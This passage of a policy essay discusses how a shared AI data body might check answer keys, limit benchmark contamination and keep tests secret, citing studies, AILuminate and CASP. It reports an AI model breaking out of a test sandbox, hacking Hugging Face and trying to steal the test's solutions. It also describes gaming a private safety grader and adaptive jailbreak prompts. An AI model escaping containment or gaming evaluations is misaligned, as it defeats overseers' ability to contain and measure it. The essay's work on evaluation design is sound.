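Flags were much less reliable in cybersecurity tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports on about 1,000 items where models tended to disagree with the official answer. An AI verifier with access to outside sources found that the official answer was wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%. Replacing the official answers with the models' answers would have introduced nearly three errors for each one it fixed.

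Ye and colleagues had several copies of a newer model recompute the MedCalc-Bench answers without seeing the originals, and kept an answer only if at least four of five agreed. Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the old ones 20% of the time. Because these were the most disputed cases, neither figure applies to the whole test. The physicians still judged about a quarter of the new answers they checked to be wrong, though only one physician reviewed each case.

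Similarly, the generated mathematics problems in *VeRA*'s first audit all passed, but when its makers generated harder ones, about a quarter of the 2,299 candidates failed the experts' first check. The experts could repair most of those.

A checking program can also miss errors that it shares with the program that produced the answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found such errors in tests that require a model to apply written rules. Software checks are therefore more informative when the checker and the maker have little in common. The Leipzig workshop sensibly combined software and human review. An AI system looked for typing errors, gaps and inconsistencies, and the authors reread every question that no model had solved.

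### Who decides when experts disagree

Clarifying the question settles some disagreements but not others, and the proportion depends on the subject. For the Humanity's Last Exam questions that failed Alibaba's first screening, reviewers could usually tell whether a mathematics answer was right. In engineering and the humanities, they were unsure about roughly two-thirds or more of the answers.

Members should not vote on disputed items, because a developer whose model got an item wrong has a reason to call it ambiguous. A panel of outside experts could decide and publish its reasons and any dissent. Test items that remain in dispute should not count toward scores. Training items could describe the disagreement instead of giving a single answer.

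Answers about politics and public policy are harder to check because people disagree about who should judge them. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes a benchmark it is building that outsiders can audit. Full Fact asks leading chatbots the same questions every day and scores the replies on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It started the project because no independent public body was checking chatbots in this way.

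Its first results, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks and 22 questions, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the chatbots' replies by hand, and published the questions and the model answers they had written. No chatbot repeated the main false claims on the sensitive topics, but some gave outdated figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A shared data body could avoid such errors in its own answers by labelling every item about the law with a date and a place.

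Anyone who disagrees with Full Fact's model answer on asylum support can read it and object. But Full Fact still writes the answers and does the scoring, and 22 questions cover little ground. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reached a much harsher verdict. It collected 12,542 expert-judged replies from four chatbots, according to *Introducing NewsBench*. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time, though only about 36% contained a factual error. The other failures were due to bias or poor choice of sources.

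The gap between 36% and 90% depends on what the judges count as a failure. A shared body should report factual errors separately from judgements about balance, since its members can correct a wrong voting deadline without agreeing on politics. It could also store only questions that a named authority, such as an election office, can settle.

### One source, one mistake

If five developers train on the same questions, a mistake in those questions reaches all five models. News agencies have the same problem. In November 2022, AP relied on one anonymous American official to report that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland. News sites around the world repeated the report, and AP withdrew it the next day. Correcting a trained model is harder than replacing a web page.

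Errors already spread from one test to another. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared unchanged in later tests built from it. Later users treated the published answers as settled.

Pooling can still reduce the total number of errors, because five developers together can pay for more checking than one. Suppose 10% of the answers in each developer's own set are wrong, compared with 3% in a shared set. Across 100 questions, the five models would learn a total of 50 wrong answers from separate sets and 15 from a shared one. But if the errors in the separate sets were independent, all five models would be wrong on the same question only once in 100,000 questions. With the shared set, all five would be wrong on three questions in every 100.

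An error in shared data matters most in medicine, because a patient who asks a second chatbot for confirmation would get the same wrong dose. An AI checker trained on the same data might also approve it. Keeping separate datasets offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent, because developers hire experts through the same firms, rely on the same textbooks and train on the same web archive.

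The body could keep some of that protection by asking a second group of experts, working from different sources, to write their own answers to its highest-risk questions before each release. Members that still buy some medical data elsewhere could also compare the two sets and report the questions on which they differ.

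## Can one body supply both training data and secret tests?

Once experts have checked a question, a shared data body has to decide whether to give it to members for training or keep it secret for testing. Training data is worth more in total as more members use it, but a test question becomes unreliable once a model has trained on it. The body would therefore want to share its training data as widely as possible and hide its test questions from the same members, although the same experts might write both.

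### How much contamination raises scores

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a commercial model's score comes from having seen the test, because they have no copy of the model that never saw it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) compared copies that had and had not seen the test, using two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh generated 2,048 small database and Python tasks. In each, the model picks one of four values to complete a program, and the right answer appears only in a private list. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it scores about 25%.

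Singh then trained two versions of each model for each type of task. One version learned the list entries for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain. When Singh rebuilt them with different database layouts or code interfaces, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. A filter that removes only exact copies of test questions from training data would therefore miss some contamination.

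The size of the gain depends on Singh's set-up. Singh trained the models on each list entry 64 times and applied the extra training at less than half strength. Commercial developers' models could gain more or less.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar gain on ordinary tests. One copy of a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six tests, mostly of mathematics. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests and averaged 53.3%. A third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated copy still beat it on two of the tests.

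The developers of a family of French and English models deliberately added test questions to the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that this helped less than they expected, and that the benefit shrank as they added more. But scores also rose on some tests they had left out, by up to 17 points on a set of healthcare questions. The models may have learned some medicine from the other tests, or just become used to how examiners write questions. If one body's experts wrote both its training data and its tests, its members' models would get the same practice even if no question leaked.

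Contamination does less damage to rankings than to scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' scores on the original questions of four well-known tests with their scores on reworded versions. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it before. The inflation was similar across most of the models, so their order rarely changed. The data is from 2024 and covers older models.

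That result would reassure a hospital choosing between two models, but not a hospital deciding whether either is accurate enough to use. A data cooperative would make score inflation more uniform among its members, because a test question that slipped into the shared training data would reach all of them. Developers outside the cooperative would then look worse by comparison than they are.

### How tests wear out

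A test becomes less informative as models improve, and contamination speeds this up. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones that specialists write in controlled settings. So the questions that still distinguish models are increasingly the hard ones.

How fast a secret test wears out depends on how often the keeper uses it. If each run has a chance *c* of putting a given question into somebody's training data, the share of questions still clean after *n* runs is

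(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

If *c* were 1%, half the questions would be contaminated after 69 runs. Five members would reach that number in 14 weeks if each tested a new version every week, or in about three and a half years if each tested four releases a year. The 1% is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that the body should ration runs as well as replace questions.

### What each defence leaks

The keeper can publish a practice set and keep the official questions secret. Developers then know what to expect, and the keeper can detect some contamination. Suppose the keeper splits 2,000 questions at random and publishes half. A model later scores 82% on the public half and 74% on the secret half. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.6 points, so the model has probably trained on the published questions.

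However, practice questions also show developers the style and topics of the secret ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that developers can use released questions to generate more training data. It therefore recommends holding back a large proportion of a test, though evaluators have not agreed how much.

If the keeper runs the model on its own machines, the developer never receives the questions, but it still learns from the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, to a test of 400 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score will average about 4.7 percentage points above the true accuracy. The developer could publish that score and drop the other 19.

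On its data blog, the World Bank describes a contest that limited this problem. Entrants predicted poverty from household surveys and got feedback on the held-out data from 2015 to 2018. They had to choose a final model before the organisers ranked them on the held-out data from 2022.

Running the model on the keeper's machines also requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, and the model may attack the machines. During a test called ExploitGym, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, a new OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment. It hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to steal the test's solutions.

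A developer that does not share its weights will usually ask the tester to send questions over the internet, so the developer's servers receive every question. The tester then needs a contract that forbids the developer from storing the questions or training on them. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a private multilingual test, lists such guarantees among the proposed defences. A contract cannot stop an employee from reading the logs, and the tester cannot inspect the training data. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's training data either when it promised not to train on FrontierMath. A cooperative has somewhat more power than an ordinary tester, because it can audit members and expel them.

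Replacing test questions often limits how long a leak matters. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes a test of how well models predict text, with new material added regularly. It also notes that recent publication does not prove that a test is clean. A question posted last week may be a reworded old one. At the earlier prices, writing and checking a medical question costs about $1,300, so replacing half of a 2,000-question test each year would cost about $1.3 million, or $260,000 for each of five members.

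New editions also make scores harder to compare over time, because a lower score may mean a worse model or harder questions. The keeper can reuse some old questions in each edition to make scores comparable, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

A keeper can also ask about future events, such as the vote count in an upcoming election, because nobody can train on an answer that does not exist yet. Unpublished laboratory results can also be used, but they are less secure because the people who produced them already know them. Either kind of question works only until the answer comes out, and many subjects, such as school mathematics, offer few such questions.

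### AILuminate

MLCommons combines several of these defences in AILuminate, its test of how often chatbots give harmful answers. The test has over 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe four configurations.

| Configuration | Purpose | What grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demo prompt set | Helps developers start building their own safety tests | Up to the developer |
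| Offline practice test | In-house tuning with the full practice set | An open-source evaluator |
| Online practice test | Preparation for the official test | MLCommons' private evaluator |
| Official benchmark | The formal test, which MLCommons runs | MLCommons' private evaluator |

The private evaluator is a group of language models that judge each answer together. According to *AILuminate* (2025), a paper on the first version, MLCommons keeps the choice of models, their training data and the rule for combining their verdicts confidential. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could use it to block every answer from its own chatbot that would be marked as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. A data body should therefore protect its graders as well as its questions. Even so, a developer can use the online practice test to learn by trial and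 error which answers the private evaluator marks as unsafe.

A chatbot's grade depends on its share of unsafe answers relative to the second-best result among small open models. If that reference is 2%, a chatbot with at most 1% unsafe answers gets "Very Good", one with less than 3% "Good", one with less than 6% "Fair", and any other "Poor". "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%, whatever the reference. The evaluator's mistakes are the largest known source of error, and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

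Secret prompts can still be unrealistic. Each test conversation consists of a single prompt, whereas a determined attacker tries again. In a related study by the company PRISM Eval, software that adapted its prompts to the model's answers raised an attack's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons tested some chatbots through their developers' internet services, so the secret prompts reached those developers' servers.

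MLCommons forbids anyone to publish results from the practice tests. A developer that cites an official grade must name the model, language and version, link to or date the result, and avoid comparisons with other benchmarks. The ban on practice results stops a company from advertising a score on questions it has tuned its model to answer, but it also stops a university from publishing evidence that a highly graded chatbot fails the practice test. A shared data body could apply the ban to developers' scores for their own products and exempt independent researchers.

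### Open proteins and a blind contest

Biologists have used open training data alongside secret tests since 1994. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, supplies the training data. A separate organisation, the Protein Structure Prediction Center, runs the secret tests through a contest called CASP.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For each CASP round, laboratories send the organisers the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes they have found, or will soon find, but have not published. Teams predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The experimental structures then go into the archive, where they become training data.

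CASP's main score averages the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is 83.75. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of 92.4, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method*. Researchers have since used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

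The archive, which would cost an estimated $15 billion to recreate, let DeepMind train AlphaFold without running its own laboratories. The contest gave biologists good reason to believe the result, because no team could have trained on the answers. Other teams had the same archive and contest, so DeepMind's model design and computing power must also have mattered.

CASP gets its tests cheaply because laboratories solve the structures for their own research. The structures are by-products, like the "spontaneous" news that AP's members shared. A data body could look for similar by-products, such as software repairs that a company has not yet released or clinical results awaiting publication. It would need to agree with each supplier on how long to keep the material secret.

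The contest also uses each result first as a test and then as training data. A shared data body could do the same by releasing retired test questions to its members. But it should not build new tests by rewording those questions, because exposure still helped in Singh's experiment when the tasks looked different.

### Code that travels to the data

SimulacraBench, a contest at the leading AI research conference NeurIPS (2026), never releases its test data. Entrants write programs that predict how people in hard-to-reach groups, such as Syrian refugees, answered survey questions. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes the test data as three unpublished surveys by UNHCR (the UN refugee agency), UNICEF and the World Bank, with about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries. The organisers' earlier account, *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly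 and efficiently?* by MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, mentions four surveys and 15 countries.

Entrants send in their code, and the organisers run it on the respondents' data with the network disconnected, then return one score and the running time. To prepare, entrants receive the survey questions, the grading program and software that generates invented answers in the right format.

The score rewards honest uncertainty. A program that knows only the overall split of answers scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose respondents divide evenly between yes and no. On the usual formula, a program that gives 70% to each person's actual answer scores

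1 − ln 0.7 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.49.

A program that gives only 1% to the actual answers scores about −5.6, so confident mistakes are very costly.

Even these two numbers can leak a little information. In principle, a program could pause for one second for every respondent of a certain kind, and its author could work out how many there were from the running time. The rules also limit which models can take part. Programs can use models that the organisers download from Hugging Face, but the network is disconnected, so they cannot call models offered only over the internet, which usually include the most capable commercial ones.

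### Secret tests and outside scrutiny

Keeping a test secret also makes its errors harder to find. Members of the public found errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), by contributors from Hugging Face and elsewhere, argues that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for outsiders to scrutinise or build on.

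The UK AI Security Institute and partners created Inspect Evals, an open repository of tests that anyone can run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that keeping it reliable takes specialised infrastructure, statistical care and community coordination beyond what ordinary software needs. The institute has also worked with the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, on making scores reproducible (Ghosh, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, 2026).

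Two people can run the same test on the same model and get different scores if they use different settings. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public collection of results. Each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to read the score (IBM Research, *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*). Tools convert results from common testing software, including the UK institute's Inspect, into the format.

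Contributors may leave fields blank, including the prompts and answers. An organization that keeps its tests secret could therefore publish a full account of how it ran a test without revealing the questions or answers. Outsiders could spot an unusual setting, but they could not detect a wrong answer key.

Somebody outside the body has to see the secret questions to find wrong answers. ISED suggests sharing different amounts with the public, trusted institutions and developers. The trusted institutions could come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Inspectors from two of these institutions could recheck a random sample of secret questions each year and publish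 the error rate, but each inspector could also leak the questions.

Publishing retired questions lets everyone check the keeper's past work. The keeper can prove that it has not changed the questions by publishing a checksum of the whole test before the first model takes it. When the keeper releases the questions, anyone can recompute the checksum and compare the two.

### One body with a wall, or two bodies

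A single body could use separate staff and computers for writing training data and tests, and nobody would move between the two sides for at least a year. The members would pay for only one board, one set of lawyers and one checking procedure. If a second body cost $2 million a year to run, five members splitting the cost equally would each save $400,000 a year.

The wall would not change the body's incentives. If members' models did well on its tests, its training data would look good and more developers would pay for it. Managers would therefore have a reason to let the tests resemble the training data, much as Arthur Andersen had a reason to go easy when auditing a consulting client. If scores rose, outsiders could not tell whether the models had become better at medicine or at answering the body's style of question. A single security breach could also expose both the training data and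 the secret tests.

Splitting the work between two bodies would remove that motive but would not prevent every leak. Both might hire the same physicians through the same firms, so each should ask its writers whether they have worked for the other. The testing body could check for overlap by obtaining the training data as an ordinary user and comparing it with its secret questions on its own machines. It would drop any matching test question without telling the training body which one. The testing body could also agree by contract to give its retired questions to the training body.

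MLCommons supplies both training data and secret tests, but the overlap is small because its main training data is speech recordings and its AILuminate benchmark uses written conversations. A data cooperative could also do both as long as its training data and tests covered different subjects. If it sold medical questions for training and also graded models on medicine, for example, the tests should move to a separate body with its own directors, staff and funding. That body should be open to developers outside the cooperative on the same terms as members.
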